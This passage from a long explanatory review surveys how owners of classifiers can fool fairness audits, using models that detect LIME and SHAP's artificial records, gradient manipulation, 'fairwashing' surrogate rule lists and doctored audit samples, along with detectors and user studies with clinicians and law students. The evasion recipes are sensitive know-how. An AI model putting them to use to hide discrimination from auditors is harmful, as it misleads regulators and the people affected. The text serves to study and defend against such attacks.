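In the last row, race trails the decoys by only 0.05 in absolute size. A small sampling error, or a few artificial records that the model misclassifies as real, could put race first. This fits the fall from 84 to 67 percent on the COMPAS data. Slack and colleagues also attribute the fall to the adding-up rule, which tends to spread credit across several features when no single one is the most informative. LIME has no such rule, so its linear fit need not match the prediction for the person herself, and the jump barely affects it.

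### What the experiment leaves open

Slack and colleagues tested their approach only on extremely biased classifiers, which use one protected attribute and nothing else, although they present it as a way to hide the bias of any classifier. A real lender's model would more likely combine many features, some of them correlated with race, and the experiment does not show how well the approach would hide a weaker or less direct bias.

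The researchers also built all the classifiers themselves, so they show that an owner could deceive an auditor in this way, but not that the owner of any deployed system does so. They tested the attack on the usual versions of two methods, and a better method might resist it.

### The same weakness in gradients

A plain gradient requires no artificial records, but it has a related weakness. As the earlier example of two features that are always equal showed, real data do not determine a model's slope in directions in which the data never vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* uses this to prove that any classifier with bounded slopes has a twin. The twin gives the same output on all real data, but its gradient map $h$ is close to any target map $h^t$ that someone chooses:

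$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i-h^t_i\big)^2\le\frac dD .$$

$D$ is the number of input values, and $d$ is the number of independent directions in which real data vary. The formula assumes that attributions are scaled so that none is larger than 0.5. If pictures with 3,072 colour values varied in only 30 independent directions, the average squared error would be at most 0.01. The paper proves similar results for gradient times input and for one version of LRP.

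In its credit example, a bank's model gives sex a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for tax paid, which is always 40 percent of income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a decision. Adding 1,000 times this quantity changes the weights to 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. The explanation now makes the decision appear to depend on the applicant's finances.

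An auditor who knows the tax rule can undo the manipulation. Each extra unit of income brings 0.4 units of tax, so income's net effect is 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, as before. The paper proposes a general version of this correction, which removes the part of a gradient that points in directions where real data do not vary. In the credit example, the corrected weights are 0.90 for sex, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, both before and after the manipulation.

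The paper also reports experiments with image networks trained to produce heat maps showing the number 42 whatever the picture. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The correction largely removed the manipulation, and networks trained specifically to manipulate the corrected maps were much less successful. But the correction requires first estimating the directions in which real pictures vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small pictures of CIFAR-10, and the paper describes it as computationally demanding and challenging for larger collections such as ImageNet.

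The theorem covers only particular gradient-based methods without the correction, and the corrected gradients are the same for a model and its twin. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) overstate the result in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, where they credit this paper with proving that no post-hoc method derived from axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

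### More realistic artificial records

One defence against a model owner who exploits the difference between real and artificial records is to make the artificial ones more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three methods that do this and reduce the effect of the attack. Neighbourhood SHAP takes its background values from people similar to the person whose prediction is being explained. EMaP alters records while better preserving the overall shape of the data. CLIME restricts LIME to records that meet specified constraints.

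CLIME works only with discrete data and needs an expert to write the constraints. Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations are as good as SHAP's and keep its mathematical properties. Realistic sampling of any kind also has the same drawback as conditional SHAP scores, which cannot separate race from a close proxy.

### Detecting inconsistent answers

Carmichael and Scheirer propose looking for signs that the model is switching between two rules. Their detector, KNN-CAD, compares each decision with the model's decisions on similar real records that the auditor has collected. It uses two distances: $d_{\text{same}}$, to nearby real records with the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$, to nearby ones with the opposite decision. The score is

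$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}.$$

Suppose the model labels an altered record low risk, but the nearby low-risk records are at a distance of 3 and the nearby high-risk ones are at a distance of 1. The score is then 0.25, which is suspiciously low. If low scores are much more common among artificial records than among real ones, the auditor has evidence of an attack.

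Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three data sets and reduced each model's comparison to a score, which is higher when an attack is more likely. For SHAP, any cut-off from 0.00 to 0.12 separated the honest models from the deceptive ones. For LIME, the cut-off had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because an honest model scored 0.11 on the COMPAS data and a deceptive one scored 0.12 on the communities data. The honest model scored so high because LIME's artificial records are so unrealistic that even an honest model's outputs on them look strange. An auditor with new data could not count on choosing a cut-off within such a narrow range.

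The auditor can also discard the suspicious records and generate replacements until there are enough for an explanation. On the COMPAS data, this brought race back among the top features.

The method needs real records, which can be expensive or difficult to collect, and an auditor may have to pay for every query. A burst of thousands of queries could also alert the owner, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading them out. They tested the method only on the original attacks and did not consider an owner who uses the harmless rule irregularly. Such an owner would be harder to detect.

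### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment, with almost the same results. They then varied how well the deceptive model could recognise artificial records, measured by F1, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. LIME kept identifying race until F1 reached about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually.

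Their combined method multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Its accuracy in identifying race stayed above 0.8 until F1 reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's. However, the deceptive models in this test were built to fool either LIME or SHAP alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would require a model built to fool the combination. They also did not test whether the multiplied scores explain ordinary models well.

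If LIME gives race a score of 0.0, as it did for the defendant described earlier, multiplying that score by SHAP's always gives 0. A model that completely hides race from LIME can therefore also hide it from the combined method.

### Explaining only real decisions

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid artificial records altogether. Their method needs only a set of real cases and the decisions the model has already made on them. It fits one simple model to all of these decisions, so that any subset $J$ of a person's features gives a reasonable estimate:

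$$C(x)\approx F\Big(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Big).$$

$C(x)$ is the recorded decision, $G$ is the starting estimate before any features are known, and $F$ converts the total to a probability. The term $f_j(x_j)$ is how much knowing feature $j$ should change the estimate, and it is used as that feature's importance. During fitting, the software hides features at random, so each term has to be useful whichever other features are available.

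Rawal and colleagues recreated the attacks in ten experiments on the same three data sets, half with models built to fool LIME and half with models built to fool SHAP. Rule of Thumb ranked the protected attribute first in more than 89 percent of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. LIME or SHAP did so in at most 5 percent of cases in nine of the ten experiments. SHAP did better in the original study, where it still ranked race first for up to a third of defendants, so the size of Rule of Thumb's advantage may depend on details of the set-up.

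They describe Rule of Thumb as invulnerable to such attacks, but the experiments support this only for attacks aimed at LIME and SHAP. Nobody built a model to deceive Rule of Thumb itself. A model's owner could not use the same trick, because Rule of Thumb never runs the model on artificial records. But an owner who supplied the decisions for it to analyze could leave out the most revealing ones.

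Rule of Thumb also measures what predicts a model's decisions, which may differ from what the model uses. Like ProPublica's regression, it cannot distinguish race from a feature that always coincides with it. Its simplest form, which fits a straight line for each feature, could also attribute a curved effect of age to race.

### Counting decisions by group

An auditor can expose the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built by comparing the percentage of Black defendants labeled high-risk with the percentage of other defendants given that label, and no explanation method is needed. Under the biased rule, these are 100 percent and 0 percent, the largest possible demographic parity gap.

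The model built to fool SHAP departs from the race-only rule in 9 percent of cases on the COMPAS data. If departures are equally common in both groups, 91 percent of Black defendants and 9 percent of the others get a high-risk label, a gap of 82 percentage points. Under the same assumption, if the model followed the rule in only 75 percent of cases, as it does on the communities data, the gap would still be 50 points.

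The owner cannot hide this gap by treating artificial records differently, since the count includes only real people. To narrow it, the owner would have to make fewer biased decisions. But the auditor needs to know each person's race, which a lender may not have recorded. The cases should also come from actual use, because an owner who knew in advance which records the auditor would submit could apply the harmless rule to those.

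Another simple check is to change only the race in a real record and resubmit it. The edited record will often look like another real one, and the biased rule would then give the opposite answer. However, a model might still detect that the record is artificial.

A model can produce a gap in outcomes without using group membership, as the age-only score did. An auditor who needs to know whether a model uses race directly, for example to decide how to fix it, therefore has to investigate further.

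Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their group and are both approved. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Counting approvals would show no difference between them, but a small increase in debt could lead the model to reject the first applicant but not the second.

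## Fair-looking rule lists for an unfair model

The attacks on LIME and SHAP required tampering with the model, but an owner who supplies the explanation can mislead an auditor without doing so. The owner keeps using the unfair model to make decisions, trains a surrogate that reproduces most of its decisions but treats the groups more equally, and presents the surrogate as the explanation. *Fairwashing* gave this practice its name in 2019. In the paper's main scenario, a group of people complain that a company's model has treated them unfairly and demand to know how it reached its decisions. The company knows who they are, so it can fit the surrogate to their records.

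### Many surrogates for one model

The practice works because many simple models can copy a black box about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, define it as

$$R=\{f : L(f)\le(1+\tau)\,L(f^{*})\}.$$

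Here $L$ measures how badly a surrogate copies the black box, $f^{*}$ is a reference surrogate, such as the best one available, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. If the best rule list disagrees with a bank's model on 8 percent of applicants and $\tau$ is 0.25, the set contains every rule list that disagrees with the model on at most 10 percent.

Features such as income, occupation and education carry overlapping information, so rule lists built from different features can each match the model on most applicants but err on different ones. Their approval rates for men and women can therefore differ. A provider can present the list with the smallest gap between those rates and truthfully report its fidelity to the model, much as a lender can choose among several true counterfactuals.

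### Searching for a fair-looking list

The search program in *Fairwashing*, LaundryML, extends CORELS, the algorithm that found the three-rule recidivism model. It looks for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error}+\beta\,\text{unfairness}+\lambda K .$$

The error is the share of decisions on which the list disagrees with the black box, and the unfairness is the list's demographic parity gap. $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per rule. A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to keeping the gap small and less to copying the black box accurately. The table compares two invented lists, with $\lambda=0.005$.

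| List | Error | Gap | Rules | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.080 | 0.130 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.092 | 0.058 | 3 | 0.104 | 0.090 |

List A scores better at the lower setting because it matches the model more closely, but List B overtakes it once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.14. After finding the best list, the program removes one of that list's conditions from the search and searches again, to produce a series of alternatives. The researchers collected 50 lists for each of 12 settings, then chose the one with the highest fidelity among those whose gap was at most half the black box's.

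They tried this on two random forests, models that combine many decision trees. One used American census records (the Adult Income data) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other used ProPublica's records to predict reoffending.

| Data | Gap of the black box | Gap of the chosen list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (sex) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

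The researchers also examined both models with FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's outputs. On the census data, sex ranked second for the forest and last for the rule list. On ProPublica's data, race fell from fifth place to thirteenth. An auditor who applied such a tool to the rule list would get an accurate ranking for that list, but not for the model it is meant to explain.

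### How convincing the lists are

The census rule list could plausibly deceive people because it reproduces about nine in ten of the model's decisions. The ProPublica list is much less convincing because it contradicts the model's decision for a quarter of the people who asked for an explanation. Each person in that quarter could discover this by applying the rules to their own record, so a court would have good reason to reject the list.

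If the two groups are equal in size, changing 9 percent of one group's decisions, or 4.5 percent of all decisions, is enough to lower the gap from 0.17 to 0.08. The rule list disagreed with the forest on 25.2 percent of decisions. Most of that disagreement therefore comes from how poorly this short list copies the forest, and a better type of surrogate might hide as much of the gap with far fewer errors.

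*Fairwashing* also produced explanations for individuals. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income group, LaundryML searched for a rule list that gave her the same result and had a small gap among similar people. At the highest setting of $\beta$, it found a list with no gap for each woman. This was easy to achieve because each list had to match the model's decision for only one person. Even a rule that puts everyone in the lower income group would pass, since it matches the model's decision for any of these women and has a gap of zero.

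### How much unfairness a given fidelity can hide

Suppose a bank's model decides on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. It approves 600 from group A and 430 from group B, a gap of 17 percentage points. The table shows two ways a surrogate could hide the gap.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 600 | 430 | 17 points | | | |
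| Surrogate 1 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 100% | 83% | 91.5% |
| Surrogate 2 | 515 | 515 | 0 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

Surrogate 1 approves 170 more people from group B. That is 17 percent of the group but only 8.5 percent of all applicants, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 91.5 percent can show no gap. Surrogate 2 approves 85 more people from group B and refuses 85 whom the bank approved in group A. Its fidelity is the same in both groups, so even comparing fidelity group by group would not reveal the deception.

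The direction of the errors reveals it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that

$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\bar r_1-\bar r_0 ,$$

where $E$ is the surrogate, $B$ is the black box, and $\bar r_g$ is the average of $E(x)-B(x)$ over group $g$. Each decision is 1 or 0, and the gaps keep their signs. Wrongly approving someone counts as +1 and wrongly refusing someone as −1, so errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. For surrogate 2, the averages are −0.085 in group A and +0.085 in group B. The difference is −0.17, exactly the gap that has vanished.

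Small minorities are easier to misrepresent. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants, changing 17 percent of its decisions would affect only 1.7 percent of the total, so a surrogate with no gap could reach a fidelity of 98.3 percent. In general, a surrogate with fidelity $f$ can misstate the gap by up to $(1-f)/q$, where $q$ is the smaller group's share of the population. At 95 percent fidelity, the error can reach 10 percentage points when the groups are equal in size and 50 percentage points when one group is a tenth of the population.

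These figures are limits because they assume no restriction on which decisions the surrogate can change. A short rule list that never mentions race or sex may be unable to pick out the people whose decisions would have to change. But Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc explanation can certify a model as fair, and the arithmetic supports this claim for surrogates judged by overall fidelity.

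### Better copies, new people and new models

Aïvodji and colleagues tested how close real surrogates come to these limits. They used four data sets, several types of black box, four definitions of fairness and three types of surrogate: rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions. The figures below are for logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the black box, across all the black boxes and definitions of fairness tested.

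| Data | Groups | Parity gap of the black boxes | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Aged 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% |
| Credit default | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% |

The credit-default result provides little evidence about concealment, because there was hardly any gap to conceal. The other three results are more worrying, and fidelity on the COMPAS data is higher than in 2019. Requiring the surrogate to look fair reduced its fidelity only slightly. However, a logistic regression with a coefficient for each of 40 columns, as in the census data, is harder to read than a short rule list.

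In 2019, the lists had copied the black box slightly less well for people outside the group that complained, but Aïvodji and colleagues found that an auditor would seldom expose a tailored surrogate by testing it on people the provider did not know about. On held-out records, the surrogates had similar fidelity and similar gaps, and only a minority of cases showed a drop large enough to raise suspicion.

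The surrogates also often matched models other than the one they were built to explain. In one example from the census data, a surrogate matched a neural network on 95 percent of decisions and three other types of model on 93 to 95 percent. A company could therefore replace its model and keep the old explanation. Some combinations of surrogate and model failed. All the models had learned the same task from the same data, so the test does not show what would happen if the applicants or the lending policy changed.

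Since fidelity does not reveal whether a provider has picked a fair-looking surrogate, Aïvodji and colleagues propose estimating how much fairer a provider could make the model look. For a given level of fidelity, a program searches for the surrogates with the smallest and largest fairness gaps. If even the smallest gap is close to the black box's own, the provider can do little to make the model look fairer. The range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS, which is consistent with the difference in fidelity between them. Because the measure estimates only what a provider could do, a wide range is not evidence that a particular provider has done it.

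### Comparing errors across groups

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, asked whether an auditor could recognise a surrogate that somebody had deliberately made to look fair. They first prove that a surrogate can understate unfairness without any such intention. Suppose it approves a share $T$ of the people the black box approves and a share $F$ of those it refuses, and that both shares are the same in the two groups. Its gap is then

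$$\Delta_I=(T-F)\,\Delta_B ,$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the black box's gap. With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, a gap of 17 points appears as 13.6. Only a perfect copy would show the full 17.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the black box is unfair. This conclusion applies only to surrogates whose error rates are equal across groups. A surrogate that errs more in one group can also overstate the gap, but they set that case aside because an owner would have no reason to present such a surrogate. The proof does establish that a smaller gap in the surrogate is not enough to show dishonesty.

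Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, therefore compares errors between groups. For each group, it calculates $T$, $F$ and the two matching shares for refusals. It then measures the difference between the two groups' rates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the rates are identical. If the result exceeds a threshold, the detector reports fairwashing.

Both surrogates in the bank example show signs of this kind. Surrogate 1 approves none of the people the bank refused in group A but 30 percent of those the bank refused in group B. Surrogate 2 approves 86 percent of the people the bank approved in group A and all of those the bank approved in group B, even though its overall fidelity is the same for both groups.

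Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on the census, bank-marketing and COMPAS data. The divergence rose as they forced the surrogates to look fairer. When decision trees explained a random forest trained on COMPAS, halving the trees' gap increased the divergence fourfold.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered an owner who knows about the detector and keeps the divergence below its threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 gave no protection because the owner could still present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the owner could show was 0.107. They describe the detector as robust based on results like this one, but the owner could still hide half of the unfairness.

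### Unequal errors without deception

Lowering the threshold further would make concealment harder but could also reject surrogates built without any intent to deceive. Balagopalan and colleagues trained surrogates simply to copy their models, using data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Differences in fidelity between groups reached 7 percent, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was as much as 21 percent below the overall average. Giving the groups equal weight in training, or focusing on the group with the worst results, reduced the differences in some settings but did not remove them. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) reports that such disparities were more common when the underlying model was complex and non-linear, which is also when people are most likely to want a surrogate.

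These studies measured fidelity and other qualities of explanations, not the divergence that FRAUD-Detect uses, so they do not show how many false alarms it would raise. They do show that unequal errors alone cannot prove intent. The normal level of divergence depends on the data and the type of model, so no single threshold will suit every audit. An auditor could estimate that level by training several surrogates on the same decisions without a fairness penalty. If the provider's surrogate diverged far more than any of them, the auditor would have reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

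FRAUD-Detect requires only the surrogate, the complainants' records and groups, and the decisions they received, so an auditor can use it without access to the black box. The groups and decisions are already enough to calculate the black box's gap between groups among those people, so the detector is mainly useful for showing that the explanation was misleading.

### Audit samples altered to look fair

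Calculating the gap directly does not help if the provider chooses the cases. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study a provider that gives an auditor a sample of its records, selected or edited so that the model appears to comply. A supervisory authority with access to all the records then checks whether the sample is representative.

The disparate impact ratio is the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. Approval rates of 30 and 60 percent give a ratio of 0.5, and a common standard requires at least 0.8. On seven data sets with ratios from 0.30 to 0.69, Lafargue and colleagues simulated several ways of altering the sample and applied seven statistical tests. Some tests compared only the groups and decisions, and others the full records. The table gives the highest ratio the researchers achieved in a sample that passed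 all seven tests.

| Data | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On four of the data sets, no altered sample reached 0.8 without failing a test. Samples with edited personal details were the easiest to catch, especially with tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when a sample contains a record missing from the full data. Tests based on the Wasserstein distance measure how far the records have moved, so they can miss many small edits. Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining tests for this reason.

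The tests failed on the other three data sets for two reasons. For income and travel time, the true ratios were already close to 0.8, so small changes were enough. In the bank-fraud data, the outcome occurs in only about 1 percent of cases. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 such cases, perhaps 15 from one group and 5 from the other. Moving five cases from the first group to the second would make the counts equal, and random sampling can easily shift such small counts by two to four.

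Larger samples vary less by chance, which is why almost every ratio in the table is lower at 20 percent than at 10. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to require large samples, keep the right to see the full data, and avoid letting the provider choose the cases. An authority that can see the full data can calculate the true ratio itself, so its main use for the tests, as with FRAUD-Detect, is to show that the provider submitted misleading evidence.

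### What an auditor needs to measure the gap

Counting real decisions by group would expose the race-only classifiers, and it works here too, without access to the model's internals. The provider must not choose the sample, and the sample must be large enough. In the bank example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 17-point gap would be about 13 to 21 points with 1,000 people per group, and about 3 to 31 points with 100 per group.

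Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, reach a similar conclusion by experiment. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and used neural networks to estimate each one's parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and larger estimating networks improved the results more than access to the classifiers' internal layers did. But access to the internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Companies often refuse such access to protect trade secrets, so Goyal and colleagues suggest auditors could sometimes negotiate for more data instead. Their classifiers had only five inputs, and commercial models may behave differently.

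An auditor who sends test cases to the provider has to trust that the answers match what real applicants would get. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several defences, such as checking the answers against an independent source or requiring a cryptographic proof of fairness. Another is to hide the test cases within a larger set, so that the provider cannot tell which answers the audit uses. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) builds a prototype of this defence but acknowledges that the provider knows the larger set and can try to adjust its answers across all of it.

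A provider can also change its decisions after passing an audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that every case outside the audit gives the provider some room to do this, and that enlarging the audit brings diminishing returns unless it covers nearly every case the provider could manipulate. In its experiments, the changes were much smaller than the worst case. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by collecting decision letters from applicants, since the provider cannot alter a letter it has already sent. But refused applicants are probably more likely to volunteer their letters, so the sample may not be typical.

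## Clinicians shown explanations from a biased model

A fair-looking surrogate misleads people by hiding what the model does. Even an explanation that reveals a model's fault protects nobody if the people who see it follow the model anyway. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested this on hospital clinicians in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023.

### Diagnosing respiratory failure

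The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each worked through nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to the trade publication The Hospitalist, each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged, separately for each condition, whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

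Clinicians diagnosed the first two cases alone, the next six with an AI model's predictions, and the last with a hypothetical colleague's advice. The predictions came with heat maps for 226 randomly assigned clinicians and without them for the other 231. A deliberately biased model made the predictions in three of the six AI cases, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

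The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so it gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones is a sign of age, so the heat maps revealed the spurious cue, which heat maps often fail to do. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the fault obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

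| Model | Heat map | Change from baseline (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 73% |
| Standard | No | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost by seeing biased predictions, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The 457 clinicians made at most about 4,100 assessments with biased predictions. If these were all independent, the 95 percent interval for the benefit of heat maps would run from about −1 to +5 points. The true interval must be wider, because each clinician contributed several answers. The results are consistent with no benefit or a modest one, but a full recovery is very unlikely. The 1.5-point advantage of heat maps with the standard model is just as uncertain.

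Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. In one published example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heat map highlighted only bones.

Biased predictions lowered accuracy much more than sound ones raised it. At the rates in the table, predictions without heat maps would lower average accuracy if more than 20 percent of them were biased, and predictions with heat maps would do so if more than 33 percent were. In the study, 50 percent of the predictions were biased.

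### What vignettes and heat maps leave open

Clinicians answering a web survey cannot examine the patient or order another test, and their wrong answers harm nobody. On a hospital ward, real consequences might make them more careful, but time pressure might make them less careful. The participants were also younger than average and were the clinicians who treat the patient. Others, perhaps radiologists, might have understood the heat maps better.

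The two baseline cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could have influenced the comparison with baseline. This does not affect the comparison between people with and without heat maps, because the researchers assigned the heat maps at random.

A heat map shows where in an image a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. To see the fault in the age model, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones and realise that the model was ignoring the lungs. To understand why, the clinician also had to know that bone density changes with age. A plain statement that the model relied on the patient's age might have worked better, but the study tested only heat maps. The result bears directly on American policy because the Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

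The result is more worrying because the fault was obvious, and clinicians would probably notice a subtler one even less often. For a similar reason, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used deliberately extreme examples of unsafe advice to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous recommendations. But it gave the same explanations with the safe and unsafe advice for each patient, so the explanations could not have helped doctors tell the two apart. Jabbour's study is the better test of explanations because its heat maps differed between the sound and biased models.

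### Law students and a bail model

In the hospital study, the explanation exposed the model's fault. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, compared explanations that expose a model's fault with others that leave it out. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 reported some familiarity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students clearly chose to exclude race and gender, and they most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used the records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. One of its rules labelled African American men who paid no rent as risky.

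The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and test whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. The other participants saw one of three surrogates, also written as rules. In all, 41 students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
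|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate A | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate B | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate C | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot explain the differences in trust. Most participants rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the rules and accepted it when they did not. The reasons they gave fit this pattern. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told participants beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this did not prevent the effect.

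Each group had only about ten people, and 9.1 percent is one person in eleven. Even so, a gap as large as one in eleven against seven in ten would arise less than 1 percent of the time if the rules shown made no difference. The gap between 70 and 88 percent is too small, in groups this small, to show that including the jail and court record raised trust further. The paper's headline claim that trust rose 9.8 times also deserves little weight, because the increase would have been about half as large if one more person had trusted the original model.

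Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a condition under which an acceptable-looking surrogate must exist. Let $L$ be the share of cases in which two sets of decisions differ, $B$ the biased model and $E$ its best surrogate of any kind. The best surrogate without forbidden features, $E_+$, then satisfies

$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A .$$

$\epsilon_R$ is how often $B$ disagrees with the best complex model that avoids the forbidden features. $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from excluding those features from a surrogate for that complex model. If $E$ errs in 1 percent of cases, $\epsilon_R$ is 2 percent, and $\epsilon_A$ is 1 percent, then a surrogate that does not use race can reach a fidelity of at least 94 percent. Both quantities are small when other features, such as a postcode, reveal race.

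In a follow-up, six more students could query the model through the software that had produced the surrogates, for example to check how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This suggests that people judge a model better when they can choose what to ask about it, though six people are too few to estimate how much better.

### Competence and prior belief

Clinicians were slightly more accurate when heat maps were added to the biased predictions. This result does not support the idea that people follow a faulty model because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If they did, the heat maps should have made the clinicians less accurate. The study cannot rule the idea out, however, because a heat map highlighting the wrong body part might raise trust by being there but lower it by what it shows.

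One way to separate those effects is to keep the recommendation but remove the useful content from its explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases. The researchers randomly reassigned the contribution scores among each patient's features, and experts checked that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. Clinicians then received the AI's insulin dose with the scrambled explanation and were not warned about the scrambling. A larger study with this design could settle the question, but ten cases are too few.

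People might also trust a model because its explanation agrees with what they already believe, much as data scientists choose between conflicting explanation methods partly by intuition. The bail study tests this most directly, since the researchers asked law students for their views and then built surrogates to match or contradict them. But the students' reasoning was sound, because a model that uses race is a good candidate for rejection and they had no way of knowing that two of the surrogates had left race out. The experiment shows that a provider can exploit people's beliefs about what a model should use, but not that those beliefs made anyone careless.

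Many clinicians followed the prediction even when the heat map highlighted the collarbones, which contradicted their knowledge that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Agreement with prior belief therefore cannot explain the hospital result either. Unlike participants in the bail study, who only had to judge the model, the clinicians had to diagnose a patient using several kinds of information, and they may have given the heat map little attention.

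### When checking is worth the effort

Another possible reason is that checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of checking. They tested this in five online studies with 731 people, defining overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept.

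Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$, a correct answer earns a reward $r$, and checking costs effort worth $c$ but always leads to the correct answer. Accepting the AI's answer earns $ar$ on average, while checking earns $r-c$. Checking is worthwhile if

$$c<(1-a)\,r .$$

If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and the reward is 50 cents, people should check its answer only when they value the effort at less than 10 cents. If a hard problem takes 30 cents' worth of effort to solve alone and 4 cents' worth with a good explanation, they will check only when they have the explanation. An easy problem that takes 2 cents' worth of effort is worth solving alone, so an explanation doesn't affect whether they check. If the reward is only 1 cent, checking isn't worth the effort in any of these cases.

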